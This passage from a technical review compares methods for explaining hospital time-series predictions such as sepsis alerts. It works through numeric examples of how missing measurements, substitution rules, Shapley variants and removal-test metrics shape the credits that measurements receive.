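The method needs only 20 to 300 runs of the model, but it suits some hospital models poorly. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, produces output that changes in jumps, so its slopes are zero almost everywhere. Measurement flags also cause problems for neural networks. Halfway along the line, the lactate flag is 0.5, meaning half measured, and no training record contains such a value.

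### Methods made for time series

These general methods treat heart rates at hours 3 and 4 as unrelated inputs. Several newer methods take time into account, each in a different way.

**FIT** scores how well one new observation accounts for the latest shift in the prediction. Tonekaboni and colleagues define the score as

I = KL(now ‖ before) − KL(now ‖ partial)

"Now" is the prediction from everything recorded up to this hour, and "before" is the prediction an hour earlier. "Partial" is the prediction from the earlier record plus only the new observation of interest. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one prediction is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted risks p and q, it is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when p and q are equal.

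FIT needs values for the other variables in the newest hour to compute the partial prediction. It trains a separate generative model on patient records, uses it to draw plausible values given the past and the observation of interest, and averages the resulting predictions.

If the risks in the table are taken as those averages, with 0.08 as the risk an hour before, the total shift is 0.106. Lactate alone leaves 0.016 of it unexplained and scores about 0.09, while heart rate alone leaves 0.058 and scores about 0.05. The same calculation can score a group of variables together, such as heart rate and blood pressure.

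A FIT score does not show whether a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk. A result that sharply lowered the risk would also score high, so a doctor who reads "lactate 0.09" cannot tell whether the news is good or bad. A negative score means that the observation alone would have given a worse estimate of the new prediction than no new data, not that the observation lowered the risk.

**WinIT** covers effects that arrive late. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, start from the problem that removing one measurement leaves later values of the same variable in place, and those carry much of the same information. They therefore remove a whole stretch and subtract:

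I(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b)

Here i(a, b) is the absolute change in the prediction at hour b when a generative model replaces all of one variable's values from hour a to hour b. I(a, b) is then the effect of the value at hour a on the prediction at hour b. When a equals b, nothing is subtracted.

Suppose the predicted risk at hour 6 is 0.31, and replacing lactate in hours 4 to 6 lowers it to 0.19, a change of 0.12. Replacing lactate only in hours 5 and 6 lowers the risk to 0.30, a change of 0.01, because the generative model fills in values similar to the 3.8 measured at hour 4. The measurement at hour 4 therefore gets 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11. WinIT averages these differences over the predictions from the hour of the measurement onwards, within a window of N hours, to give one score per measurement.

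Leung and colleagues simulated records in which a spike in one variable changes the outcome only after a delay. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of the true causes, WinIT scored 0.996 and FIT scored 0.002, because FIT measures only the effect on the prediction made in the same hour. WinIT has less of an advantage at the bedside because the newest measurement has no later predictions yet, so its score covers only the immediate effect. WinIT scores also don't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the prediction, because they are calculated from absolute changes.

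**Learned masks** look for a small part of the record that is enough to reproduce the prediction. In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) introduced Dynamask, which gives every variable in every hour a number m between 0 and 1. The model then receives a blend instead of the real value:

m × x + (1 − m) × μ

x is the real value and μ is the variable's average over nearby hours. (Other versions use only past hours, or blur the values over time.) A value with m = 1 passes through unchanged, and a value with m = 0 disappears into the average. The software adjusts all the m values together to minimise

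error + λ × ‖sorted(M) − rₐ‖²

The error is the difference between the model's predictions from the real and the blended record. M is the full set of m values, and rₐ is a list of the same length in which a fraction a of the entries are 1 and the rest are 0. The second term therefore pushes the mask to keep about a fraction a of the record and hide the rest, and λ sets how strongly.

In the either-or model, keeping one of the two high results is enough to preserve the prediction, so the mask may well drop the other, and chance can determine which one it drops. The remaining result is sufficient for the prediction, but a doctor could assume that the omitted one was normal. Masks also don't show whether a result raised or lowered the predicted risk.

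Averages over nearby hours also miss some patterns. If a heart rate spikes every few hours for harmless reasons, smoothing out one spike makes the record look unusual, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, therefore had a second neural network learn the substitute values along with the mask. The method, now usually called ExtremalMask, uses the blend m × x + (1 − m) × NN(x) and minimises

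λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖NN(x)‖₁ + L

NN(x) is the second network's output, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, L is the difference between the two predictions, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 by default. The middle term pulls the substitutes towards zero, which is the population average if the developer standardised the data. Without this term, the second network could copy the real record. The mask could then hide everything without changing the prediction, and no measurement would seem to matter.

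### DeltaSHAP, step by step

Nurses and doctors often care more about a change than a level, since a risk of 0.40 means one thing if it was 0.10 an hour ago and another if it was 0.70. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, applied the Shapley value to the change caused by the newest hour's measurements. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Run the model with and without the newest hour's measurements. The difference, Δ, is the change to explain.
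2. List the variables that staff measured in that hour. Every other variable gets zero credit.
3. Draw N random orderings of the listed variables. Kim and colleagues use N = 25.
4. For each ordering, start with none of the new results, so that every variable keeps its last measured value. Put the new results in one at a time, running the model after each, and record how much the output changed.
5. Average each variable's changes over the N orderings to get φ̂ⱼ.
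6. Multiply each φ̂ⱼ by Δ / Σφ̂ₖ, where the sum covers all the listed variables, so that the credits sum to Δ.

At the woman's fourth hour, Δ = 0.23 − 0.08 = 0.15. Suppose 13 of the 25 orderings put heart rate first and 12 put lactate first.

- Heart rate: (13 × 0.03 + 12 × 0.07) / 25 = 0.049
- Lactate: (13 × 0.12 + 12 × 0.08) / 25 = 0.101

The exact Shapley values are 0.05 and 0.10, so the estimates from 25 orderings are very close. With ten new measurements there would be 3.6 million possible orderings, and a sample of 25 would give rougher estimates.

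The credits already sum to 0.15, so step 6 multiplies them by 1. Every ordering starts with no new results and ends with all of them, so its changes always add up to the difference in risk between those two points. Rescaling changes the credits only if that difference is not Δ, which can happen if the software deletes the newest hour in step 1 but fills it with old values in step 4. If deleting the hour gave a risk of 0.07, Δ would be 0.16 and rescaling would raise the two credits to about 0.052 and 0.108. The extra 0.01 would reflect the passing of an hour, but rescaling would credit it to the measurements. Kim and colleagues found that leaving out step 6 made almost no difference to their results.

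Unlike FIT, WinIT and the masks, DeltaSHAP shows whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk. It also needs no generative model. But it explains only changes in risk, so the 0.08 risk the woman already had before hour 4 gets no explanation. A patient whose risk has been 0.60 all night would get an almost empty list each hour, although a doctor coming on shift would want to know why the risk is 0.60.

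The omission is worse at hour 6, when the alert appears. Suppose the risk is still 0.23 at hour 5 and then rises to 0.31, with a heart rate of 118 as the only new measurement. DeltaSHAP credits the whole 0.08 to heart rate and nothing to lactate, because staff took the blood two hours earlier. Both credits are correct for the last hour's change but misleading as reasons for the alert, since lactate contributed more than heart rate in hour 4. Her age could never appear, because it is never a new measurement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss delayed effects.

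DeltaSHAP also leaves unclear whether credit for "lactate" belongs to the result or to the decision to order the test. If the model has measurement flags, a new lactate changes the value from 1.8 to 3.8 and the flag from 0 to 1 in the same step, so a credit of 0.10 covers both. A developer could give the value and the flag separate places in the orderings, but the model would then have to run on records with a flag but no result.

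### Models that people can read directly

A different approach is to build a model whose own parts serve as the explanation. Neural networks with attention are the most common attempt. An attention layer combines information from different hours as a weighted average:

output = Σ αₜ × vₜ, with αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

vₜ is a list of numbers that represents hour t, sₜ is a learned score for that hour, and the weights αₜ are positive and sum to 1. RETAIN, a model from 2016, has one set of weights for hours and another for variables, and its developers read them as importance.

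A weight shows how much of vₜ goes into the average, not how vₜ affects the risk. Different sets of weights can also give nearly the same prediction. For example, if hours 5 and 6 hold similar information because both repeat the lactate of 3.8, weight can move from one hour to the other with little effect on the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite earlier work showing that attention weights can change considerably without affecting the predictions.

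Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GARLIC*, built an attention model for irregular intensive-care records. It handles a missing value by letting the last measurement fade towards the average:

filled value = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average, with γ = exp(−max(0, w × h + b))

h is the number of hours since the last measurement, and w and b are numbers that the model learns for each variable. If γ has fallen to 0.7 and the average is 1.8, a lactate of 3.8 becomes 3.2. The model then mixes information between variables over a short window, using a learned table of which variables influence which. After that, one attention layer weighs the variables within each hour, a recurrent network reads the hours in order, and a second attention layer weighs the hours.

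To get credits, Wang and colleagues multiply the weight of each hour by the weight of each variable within it, and trace the result back through the table of influences and the short window. Some of the credit lands on cells where staff measured nothing. The last step takes that credit and shares it equally among the variable's real measurements. (The printed formula puts the shared credit on the unmeasured cells, contrary to the text beside it, so anyone who implements the method should check.)

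The woman has only one lactate measurement, so that measurement would receive all the credit from the five hours without one. Three of those hours came before the test, when the model had only the population average and a flag of 0. An explanation that lists "lactate 3.8" could therefore include the effect of nobody having tested her earlier. Wang and colleagues describe the credits as "fully consistent with the model's forward computation", which is too strong. The trace skips the recurrent network and the final classifier, so it shows where the model put its weight but not how far each measurement changed the predicted risk.

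Additive models are much easier to read. Their score is a sum with one term per input:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

b is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve or a set of steps that a person can plot and inspect. The toy model is additive. In such a model an input adds the same amount to the score whatever the order, so its Shapley value is just its own term minus that term at the baseline. Occlusion with the same baseline gives the same number.

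Lemaire, Mellouli and Jaquet (2026), in *Temporal Sepsis Modeling*, built a sepsis model of this kind. They store each patient's hourly measurements in a table linked to the patient's entry, and software generates candidate summaries from it, such as "lowest pH where lactate is above 2.496". It favours summaries that are both informative and simple. It then divides each summary's range into intervals and keeps a small weighted subset. The classifier is a weighted form of naive Bayes, and taking logarithms of its formula gives a sum:

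log-odds of sepsis = log(prior odds) + Σ Wⱼ × log[P(xⱼ | sepsis) / P(xⱼ | no sepsis)]

xⱼ is the interval that the patient's summary j falls in, the two P terms are how common that interval is among septic and non-septic patients, and Wⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1. With 98 summaries, Lemaire and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.983 in a comparison where XGBoost reached 0.985 and a recurrent network 0.945. Another of their tables gives 0.971 for what appears to be the same model.

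### Why readability helps, and where sparse data gets in the way

The main argument for readable models is that their explanations are faithful. An occlusion credit or a LIME slope comes from a separate calculation, which can misdescribe the model even when the model's prediction is correct. An additive model calculates its prediction from the terms themselves, so reporting those terms correctly gives a faithful explanation. Developers can also inspect the whole model before any patient depends on it and remove terms that make no sense. The faithfulness argument is weaker for attention models because attention weights are only part of the calculation.

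When a model is readable, a doctor can find questionable terms and object to them, as an example from Lemaire and colleagues shows. They looked for the smallest changes that would turn one patient's prediction from septic to non-septic. The six changes included lowering the patient's minimum temperature from 37.6 to 31.3 °C and minimum pH from 7.40 to 7.27. A patient with those values would be dangerously cold and have more acidic blood, yet the predicted risk fell. Another of the six changes was to the time of hospital admission, which nobody can alter. Lemaire and colleagues advise restricting the search to variables that can change, but that would not fix the model's terms for temperature and pH.

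A readable rule can still be hard to understand. The most important summary in this model is the lowest level of carbon dioxide in exhaled breath during hours when calcium was above 8.075, and few doctors could explain why calcium should matter there. Lemaire and colleagues say that some rules still need clinical validation. Their explanations for individual patients are lists of Shapley values.

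Sparse records are another problem. Lemaire and colleagues dropped every variable with more than 20% of its values missing and kept 3,940 patients with complete hourly sequences, about half of whom had sepsis. They note that performance may differ on less complete records. The same rule would remove all 26 laboratory variables from the PhysioNet 2019 data.

A model that keeps sparsely measured variables has to handle patients who were never tested. An additive model can have a term for "no lactate test", so its explanation for an untested patient would include a line that other methods leave out. Many models instead fill in the missing values. Nie and colleagues summarise each variable by four numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the average change between consecutive measurements, and the standard deviation of those changes. A patient with no lactate test gets the population mean and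 three zeros, as does a patient with a single result equal to that mean, so no readable model built on these four numbers can distinguish the two.

Overlapping variables also remain a problem in additive models. Readers can see whether such a model uses a fast pulse or the lactate order that follows it, but a small change in the training data could shift the weight from one to the other.

### How much accuracy a simpler model gives up

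Whether a more readable model is less accurate depends on the task and on how simple the model has to be. Nie and colleagues fed their four summaries per variable to standard classifiers and compared the results with published scores for deep networks, while Wang and colleagues trained their own networks on the same two databases. Both groups used whole-stay sepsis labels, so their AUROCs don't measure the accuracy of hourly warnings.

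| Model | Source of score | PhysioNet 2019 sepsis | MIMIC-III mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on summaries | Nie and colleagues | 0.795 | 0.834 |
| XGBoost on summaries | Nie and colleagues | 0.900 | 0.859 |
| GRU-D, a recurrent network | Nie and colleagues | 0.839 | 0.857 |
| GRU-D | Wang and colleagues | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| RETAIN | Wang and colleagues | 0.781 | 0.824 |
| GARLIC | Wang and colleagues | 0.910 | 0.901 |

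In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, XGBoost on summaries matches or slightly beats the deep networks, including the best earlier one on PhysioNet, which reached 0.892. This is good evidence that predicting sepsis and mortality labels for whole stays does not require a deep network. However, the margins between models mean little, because GRU-D's sepsis score differs by almost 0.05 between the two papers, more than most of those margins. GARLIC's lead on MIMIC-III may also partly reflect different data preparation.

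A model with simple inputs can still be hard to interpret. The XGBoost version combines 100 decision trees, each with up to 32 end points, so a doctor would still need something like SHAP to explain it. Logistic regression is readable, but it scores 0.025 lower on mortality and 0.105 lower on sepsis. A hospital could reasonably accept the loss on mortality. The loss on sepsis is hard to justify for a sepsis alarm, although better-designed summaries might reduce it.

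Nie and colleagues also trained models on the measurement flags alone, without the results. XGBoost reached 0.942 for sepsis on PhysioNet, compared with 0.900 on summaries of the results, but only 0.702 for mortality on MIMIC-III. The set-up probably accounts for part of the PhysioNet figure, because the records continue after sepsis begins and the empty rows used to pad them to equal length reveal how long each patient stayed. Even logistic regression did better on the flags (0.857) than on the summaries (0.795). If a developer chose the more accurate of those two regressions, its explanations could only cite whether staff measured something in a particular hour.

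## What it means to remove a measurement

A lactate result gives a model three pieces of information it may use: the value, the fact that staff took the blood, and the time they took it. Most attributions merge all three into one number, which the software gets by removing the measurement from the record and calculating how the prediction changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods work this way, including SHAP and LIME. They list 14 different ways these methods remove an input.

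In hospital records, a missing lactate value is common and meaningful in itself. Removing a lactate value could therefore represent either an unknown result or a test that nobody did, and the designer of an explanation method has to choose between the two.

### Six substitution rules

A substitution rule determines what a method puts in place of a measurement it removes. Six such rules are common with intensive-care data, and each can produce a record that no real patient would have.

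| Rule | What the model receives instead | Unrealistic input it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The number 0 | A living patient with a heart rate of 0 |
| Population median | The middle value across patients | A systolic blood pressure below the patient's own diastolic pressure |
| Forward filling | The patient's previous value | A new test that repeats the old result exactly, if the flag stays at 1 |
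| Nearest other value | The patient's value closest in time, earlier or later | A result from the future |
| Generative model | A value drawn to fit the rest of the record | A result at an hour when nobody would have ordered the test |
| Deletion | No measurement | A blood sample with one of its results missing |

The effect of replacing a measurement with zero depends on the units. If the developer standardised the data, zero is the population average and looks ordinary. In raw units, zero is usually an impossible value. Kim and colleagues describe an all-zero baseline as the convention in ordinary SHAP.

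The nearest-value rule comes from *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* by Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), who prefer it because it approximates sampling from the patient's likely values. The rule understates the importance of lasting abnormalities. If a patient's creatinine has been about 4 for three days, the rule replaces 4.0 with 4.1, the prediction hardly changes, and the explanation assigns almost no importance to the failing kidneys. At the bedside there are no later values to choose from, so the rule becomes forward filling with the flag left at 1.

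Deletion seems the most natural rule because staff could have skipped the test, though it may produce a rare kind of record, since blood gas machines usually report lactate together with acidity and oxygen. On an hourly grid, deletion also requires choosing what value to impute in the empty cell after the software sets the measurement flag to 0.

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) defines its Shapley values in terms of the strategy for replacing absent data. It writes them as φₖ(x⁽ˢ⁾), where k is a type of data and s is the replacement strategy. Changing s gives a different quantity, and there is no reason to expect the values from two strategies to agree.

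### One lactate, four credits

Suppose a man's lactate was 4.0 mmol/L six hours ago and a new test gives 1.8. *T-FIX* (2025), which collects expert criteria for judging written explanations, lists a lactate of 2 or more as a warning sign in sepsis, so he has moved from the worrying side of the line to the reassuring one. The hospital's model is

log-odds = −3 + 0.5 × (lactate − 2) + 1.0 × flag

With a lactate of 1.8 and a flag of 1, the log-odds are −3 − 0.1 + 1.0 = −2.1, a risk of 10.9%. The credit for the new lactate is this risk minus the risk after substitution.

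| What happens to the new lactate | Lactate input | Flag | Log-odds | Risk | Credit, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays | 1.8 | 1 | −2.1 | 10.9% | – |
| Median, flag kept | 2.0 | 1 | −2.0 | 11.9% | −1.0 |
| Deletion, then median | 2.0 | 0 | −3.0 | 4.7% | +6.2 |
| Deletion, then forward filling | 4.0 | 0 | −2.0 | 11.9% | −1.0 |
| Earlier value, flag kept | 4.0 | 1 | −1.0 | 26.9% | −16.0 |

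All four credits are correct descriptions of the model. They answer different questions:

- **Median, flag kept (−1.0):** given that staff did a test, was the result better or worse than a typical one?
- **Deletion, then median (+6.2):** how does his risk compare with that of a patient nobody has tested?
- **Deletion, then forward filling (−1.0):** how did the new test change the prediction the model would otherwise have made?
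- **Earlier value, flag kept (−16.0):** how much higher would his risk be if the new result had been as bad as the last one?

A doctor who wants to know whether treatment is working needs the last answer. Software that uses deletion and the median would instead show "lactate 1.8" as a reason for concern, even though the patient's lactate has just returned to normal.

The two credits of −1.0 match by coincidence. The first reflects a small difference between 1.8 and 2.0. In the second, the fall from 4.0 to 1.8 lowers the log-odds by 1.1 and the flag raises them by 1.0, so two large effects nearly cancel. If the software treats the value and the flag as separate inputs and calculates Shapley values, the value gets −11.8 points and the flag +10.8. An alert that showed only the largest credits would probably leave out a combined −1.0, and the doctor would not learn that lactate had two large,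 opposing effects on the prediction.

Setting lactate to 0 while keeping the flag gives log-odds of −3 and a credit of +6.2. These happen to match the values for deletion and the median, but the credit now comes from comparing the patient with someone who has no lactate in his blood.

### Old results and absent tests

Just before the new result arrived, the man's lactate cell held the forward-filled 4.0 with a flag of 0, and his predicted risk was 11.9%. Replacing the 4.0 with the median lowers the risk to 4.7%, so an explanation would credit "lactate 4.0" with +7.2 percentage points. That explanation is faithful to the model, which did use the 4.0, but a doctor would read it as the current level, when the blood was drawn six hours earlier. Printing "lactate 4.0, six hours ago" would be an easy way to fix most of the problem.

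A prediction can also change as time passes, without a new measurement. An hour after the new test, if staff have not repeated it, the flag returns to 0 and his risk falls from 10.9% to 4.3%. DeltaSHAP credits only new measurements, so it would list no reason for the fall.

Forward filling also copies a result into later cells, as it did with the woman's lactate of 3.8. To remove the measurement properly, software has to delete it from the original record and rerun the imputation, so that all the copies change together. Yeo and colleagues avoid the issue by assigning credit only to cells with a real measurement. That is safe for their models, most of which take events as input and receive no filled cells. With a filled grid, the same method would discard credit for filled-in values that the model did use.

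*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) measured how much missing data can shift Shapley values. In one comparison, the mean squared difference from the complete-data values rose from 0.005 to 0.041 as the share of missing cells rose from 20% to 80%. XGBoost without imputation produced the largest shifts in most of the paper's experiments. Some of these shifts may be harmless, because XGBoost can train on the incomplete data, and the changed values may correctly describe a different model. Still, nearly 72% of the PhysioNet 2019 cells are empty, which is towards the high end of the 20% to 80% range.

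A test that nobody ordered is the hardest case, because there is no measurement to remove. For example, a patient with no lactate test has a filled-in median of 2.0 and a flag of 0. Deleting lactate and filling in the median again changes nothing, so lactate gets zero credit. But the patient's predicted risk is 4.7%, which is 7.2 points lower than the 11.9% the model would predict if a typical result and its flag were inserted.

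Methods that average over other patients do attribute some of the prediction to the absence of a test, but the amount depends on those patients. If they had a typical lactate result in 10% of hours and no test in the rest, the average risk would be 5.5% and his untested lactate would get an attribution of −0.7 points. If they had a typical result in half of all hours, the attribution would be −3.6 points for the same model and patient.

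*Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) shows the credit assigned to missing values in real hospital data, using tree models that accept them. When values are missing at random, the credit for a missing value falls between those for high and low results. For glucose, most missing values belonged to patients with low levels, so a missing value could push the prediction clearly in one direction. A clinician would need to know why the test was missing to interpret that credit.

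*The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) suggests giving the model only indicators of whether each value is present, so that its explanations match the chart. It says such models are likely to be less accurate in most cases, although the indicator-only sepsis model of Nie and colleagues appears to be an exception. An indicator-only model would also be a poor choice for this man, because the reassuring information is entirely in the measured value.

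### True to the model or true to the data

Many SHAP programs average over a range of substitutes instead of using one, and researchers disagree about which range is right. Marginal Shapley values, also called interventional, take the unknown inputs from other patients regardless of what is known about this one. Conditional Shapley values, also called observational, take them only from patients who match on the known inputs:

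marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

x_S is the set of known inputs, X′ is the remaining inputs of a randomly chosen patient, and E is an average. The two differ whenever inputs are correlated, as vital signs and measurement flags nearly always are.

In the imaginary unit described earlier, staff draw a lactate sample whenever the heart rate reaches 110, and only then. One patient in five reaches that rate. Model A has the score −2 + 2 × (heart rate reached 110), and model B has −2 + 2 × (lactate drawn). Both models give an average score of −1.6 and a score of 0 to a patient whose heart rate reaches 110, so the difference to divide among the inputs is 1.6.

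| Credits | Model A, which uses only heart rate | Model B, which uses only the lactate order |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Heart rate 1.6, order 0 | Heart rate 0, order 1.6 |
| Conditional | Heart rate 0.8, order 0.8 | Heart rate 0.8, order 0.8 |
| Causal | Heart rate 1.6, order 0 | Heart rate 0.8, order 0.8 |

The conditional credits are the same for both models because, on this unit, knowing one input reveals the other. A developer therefore could not use them to tell whether a sepsis model relies on orders. The marginal credits show which input each model uses.

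Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but its conditional Shapley values were nonzero because it is correlated with inputs the model used. Its marginal Shapley values were zero. In a linear model, an input's marginal Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its difference from the average.

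Chen and colleagues argue that each type has its use. For a bank's loan model, they ranked each applicant's inputs by credit, set the top ones to the average, and recorded how far the predicted chance of default fell. The marginal ranking lowered it much more. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since for a linear model the marginal credit is exactly the drop that the test measures. Their other experiment simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. There the conditional values found more of the true genes, because they spread credit across correlated genes that a sparse model had left out. (A model that itself spread weight across correlated genes did about as well with marginal values, and took seconds to fit where the conditional calculation took six hours.)

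Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject the conditional version as a way of dropping inputs. Software can set a model's lactate flag to 0 without changing the patient, so they think the other inputs should not change either. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective".

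The first argument for conditional values is that marginal values require running the model on unrealistic records. To explain a prediction on the imaginary unit, the marginal method has to use a patient with a pulse of 118 and no lactate order, a combination that never occurs there. Models A and B can handle such a record because they are linear, but a neural network trained without similar examples could output almost anything. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, says that marginal values are known to mislead for this reason when inputs depend strongly on each other. Covert and colleagues add a formal argument that only conditioning removes an input in a way consistent with the standard rules of probability.

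Measurement flags make the objection stronger. When missing values are filled with the median, a lactate cell with a flag of 0 always holds the median. A method that draws the value and the flag from different patients can pair a lactate of 6.2 with a flag of 0, a combination that never occurs in the table. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that draws every absent input separately, which produces even more impossible combinations. The analysts in that study rated this variant's explanations the clearest, so users cannot be relied on to notice the problem.

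The software's default settings often determine the choice. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the standard version of SHAP for tree models such as XGBoost, use marginal values unless the developer selects another option.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, shown in the last row of the table. It measures how the prediction would change if someone changed an input in the real world and its consequences followed. A faster pulse leads staff to order lactate, so with model B the method credits the pulse with 0.8 through the order and reports this as an indirect effect. Ordering lactate does not speed up the pulse, so with model A the order gets no credit. This is probably closest to how a doctor thinks, but someone has to supply the causal relationships, and few units follow a rule as simple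 as this one.

Marginal credits are the better starting point for explaining why the model raised an alert, provided that the software keeps each value consistent with its flag. Changing the value and flag together keeps them consistent but merges their credits again. The software can separate the credits by adding the test first and then its result, since staff have to do a test before it can have a result. For the man with the lactate of 1.8, it can go from no test (4.7%) to a test with a typical result (11.9%) to his actual result (10.9%). A real patient could have any of these records. The explanation would read "staff tested lactate, +7.2; the result was slightly better than typical, −1.0", and the two credits add up to the +6.2 given by deleting the measurement and filling in the median.

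### Separating "what" from "when"

That calculation leaves out the third piece of information, the time. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of time by shuffling a patient's events into different orders and calculating a Shapley value for each event at each position. An event's value importance is the average of its Shapley values over all positions, and its position importance is the slope of a straight line fitted to them. If a lactate test has a Shapley value of 0.02 as the first of three events, 0.05 as the second and 0.08 as the third, its value importance is 0.05 and its position importance is 0.03 per position.

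Hill and colleagues applied OrdShap to models of death and length of stay in MIMIC-III and eICU. For one patient, standard SHAP gave high credit to a bedside glucose test. OrdShap attributed most of that credit to the test's position, with a late test contributing to a longer predicted stay. They find this sensible because glucose tests are routine and usually provide little information about a patient's condition.

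The name "value importance" is misleading because the method removes the whole event, so the score covers both the result and the fact that staff did the test. Position means place in the sequence, so the basic version treats a gap of ten minutes the same as a gap of ten hours. Shuffling also creates odd histories where a drug may come before the blood result that prompted it.

Position-aware eXplanation (PaX), presented in *Interpreting Sepsis Prediction through Positional Explanation* (ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference), applies the same idea to sepsis prediction. It splits each attribution into a "what" score for the measurement and a "when" score for its position in time. The paper applies PaX to three sequence models, Mamba, GPT-2 and MedGemma, using data from PhysioNet and MC-MED, a set of emergency department records. It reports better agreement with clinical expertise and finds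 positional biases that standard attributions hide. For example, a model would have a positional bias if it gave extra weight to the latest entries regardless of their content. The workshop paper *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction*, apparently a forerunner, reported higher faithfulness scores than existing methods for GPT-2 and Mamba.

A "when" score would help a doctor distinguish a model that responds to a recent rise in lactate from one that responds to a high level at admission. But PaX assigns its "what" score to the measurement as a whole, which combines the value with the decision to test. A high "what" score for lactate may therefore still come from the decision to test. Better agreement with clinical expertise is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model.

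*SepsisLens* (2026) builds this distinction into its model, which represents how each variable's value changed, when staff measured it, and whether they ever did. A patient who has never had a lactate test therefore has a distinct state instead of an imputed median. The model keeps the variables separate until the final step, which combines them into a risk. But it breaks that risk down by variable and organ, so lactate's share may still mix the effects of its value and its timing.

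### Models that read events

Most explanation methods for time series require a full grid with a number in every cell. Models that take a list of events as input have no such grid, so researchers who want to use these methods have to rebuild them, which involves more choices about how to remove a measurement. Yeo and colleagues describe their choices in unusual detail.

Yeo and colleagues' main model represents each event as the sum of three vectors, for the value, the variable and the time. Integrated gradients needs a baseline to compare this sum with. An all-zero baseline removes all three parts, so the credit reflects the existence of the measurement. A baseline with the same variable and time but the median value changes only the first part, so the credit reflects how unusual the result was. They tried both and kept the median because it scored better on faithfulness tests. That is a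 fair way to compare methods, but a hospital that did the same would be using a benchmark score to choose whether its explanations were about the result or about the decision to test.

Dynamask multiplies each event's vector by a number between 0 and 1 while it searches for the best mask, but a vector multiplied by 0.5, for example, does not correspond to any measurement. Yeo and colleagues round the final mask so that each event is either kept or replaced.

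The generative models in the standard versions of FIT and WinIT assume regular, complete data. Yeo and colleagues tried training the generator to account for the gaps, but the version that worked best had no generator and deleted events instead. With deletion, FIT measures how well one new result explains a shift in the prediction as if staff had measured nothing else that hour, whereas it originally treated the other results as unknown.

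Yeo and colleagues also adapted ExtremalMask, TimeX and TimeX++ (the last two train a second network to produce the explanations) for event-based models, but all three ranked events little better than chance. The researchers attribute the poor results to their adaptations and left the three methods out of their main comparison. A hospital with an event-based model therefore cannot assume that a method that works well on complete data will work on its own records.

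## Removal tests on MIMIC-III and PhysioNet 2019

Most researchers evaluate explanations with a removal test, because they can't check them directly against the true reasons for a neural network's prediction. They remove the measurements that a method ranks highest, run the model again and record how far the prediction moves. If the ranking is faithful, the change should be large, and removing the lowest-ranked measurements should change little. Researchers can run the test on thousands of patients without a doctor, so papers that introduce an explanation method usually include one. The result depends on how they add up the changes and what they substitute for the removed measurements.

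### Five measures on four measurements

Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 0.31 from four measurements, and would give 0.20 without any of them. A high lactate adds 0.12, a normal blood pressure subtracts 0.09, a fast heart rate adds 0.06 and a raised temperature adds 0.02. Method A ranks the measurements by the size of their effect: lactate, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature. Method B puts the measurements that raised the risk first: lactate, heart rate, temperature, blood pressure.

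Removing the measurements one by one in method A's order changes the risk from 0.31 to 0.19, then 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20. In method B's order, the risk changes to 0.19, then 0.13, 0.11 and 0.20.

**Comprehensiveness** is the original prediction minus the prediction without any of the top-ranked measurements. **Sufficiency** is the original prediction minus the prediction from the top-ranked measurements alone, so a low value is good. The **area over the perturbation curve** (AOPC) is comprehensiveness averaged over several numbers of removed measurements, here one, two and three.

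The other two measures come from Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, who add up the size of every single step. Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) is

CPD = |f(x₀) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| + … + |f(x_{K−1}) − f(x_K)|

where f is the model and x_k is the record without its k top-ranked measurements. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum with the lowest-ranked measurements removed first, so a low value is good.

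| Measure | Better if | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top two removed | High | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Sufficiency, top two kept | Low | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| AOPC, one to three removed | High | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| CPD, top two removed | High | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| CPP, bottom two removed | Low | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Method A ranks the measurements correctly by importance but does worse on the first three metrics, because removing the reassuring blood pressure raises the predicted risk again and cancels most of the effect of removing lactate. Jang and colleagues call this the cancel-out problem and argue that it has led researchers to prefer methods that pick measurements that all move the risk in the same direction. CPD adds the fall of 0.12 and the rise of 0.09 for a total change of 0.21, so method A scores better on it.

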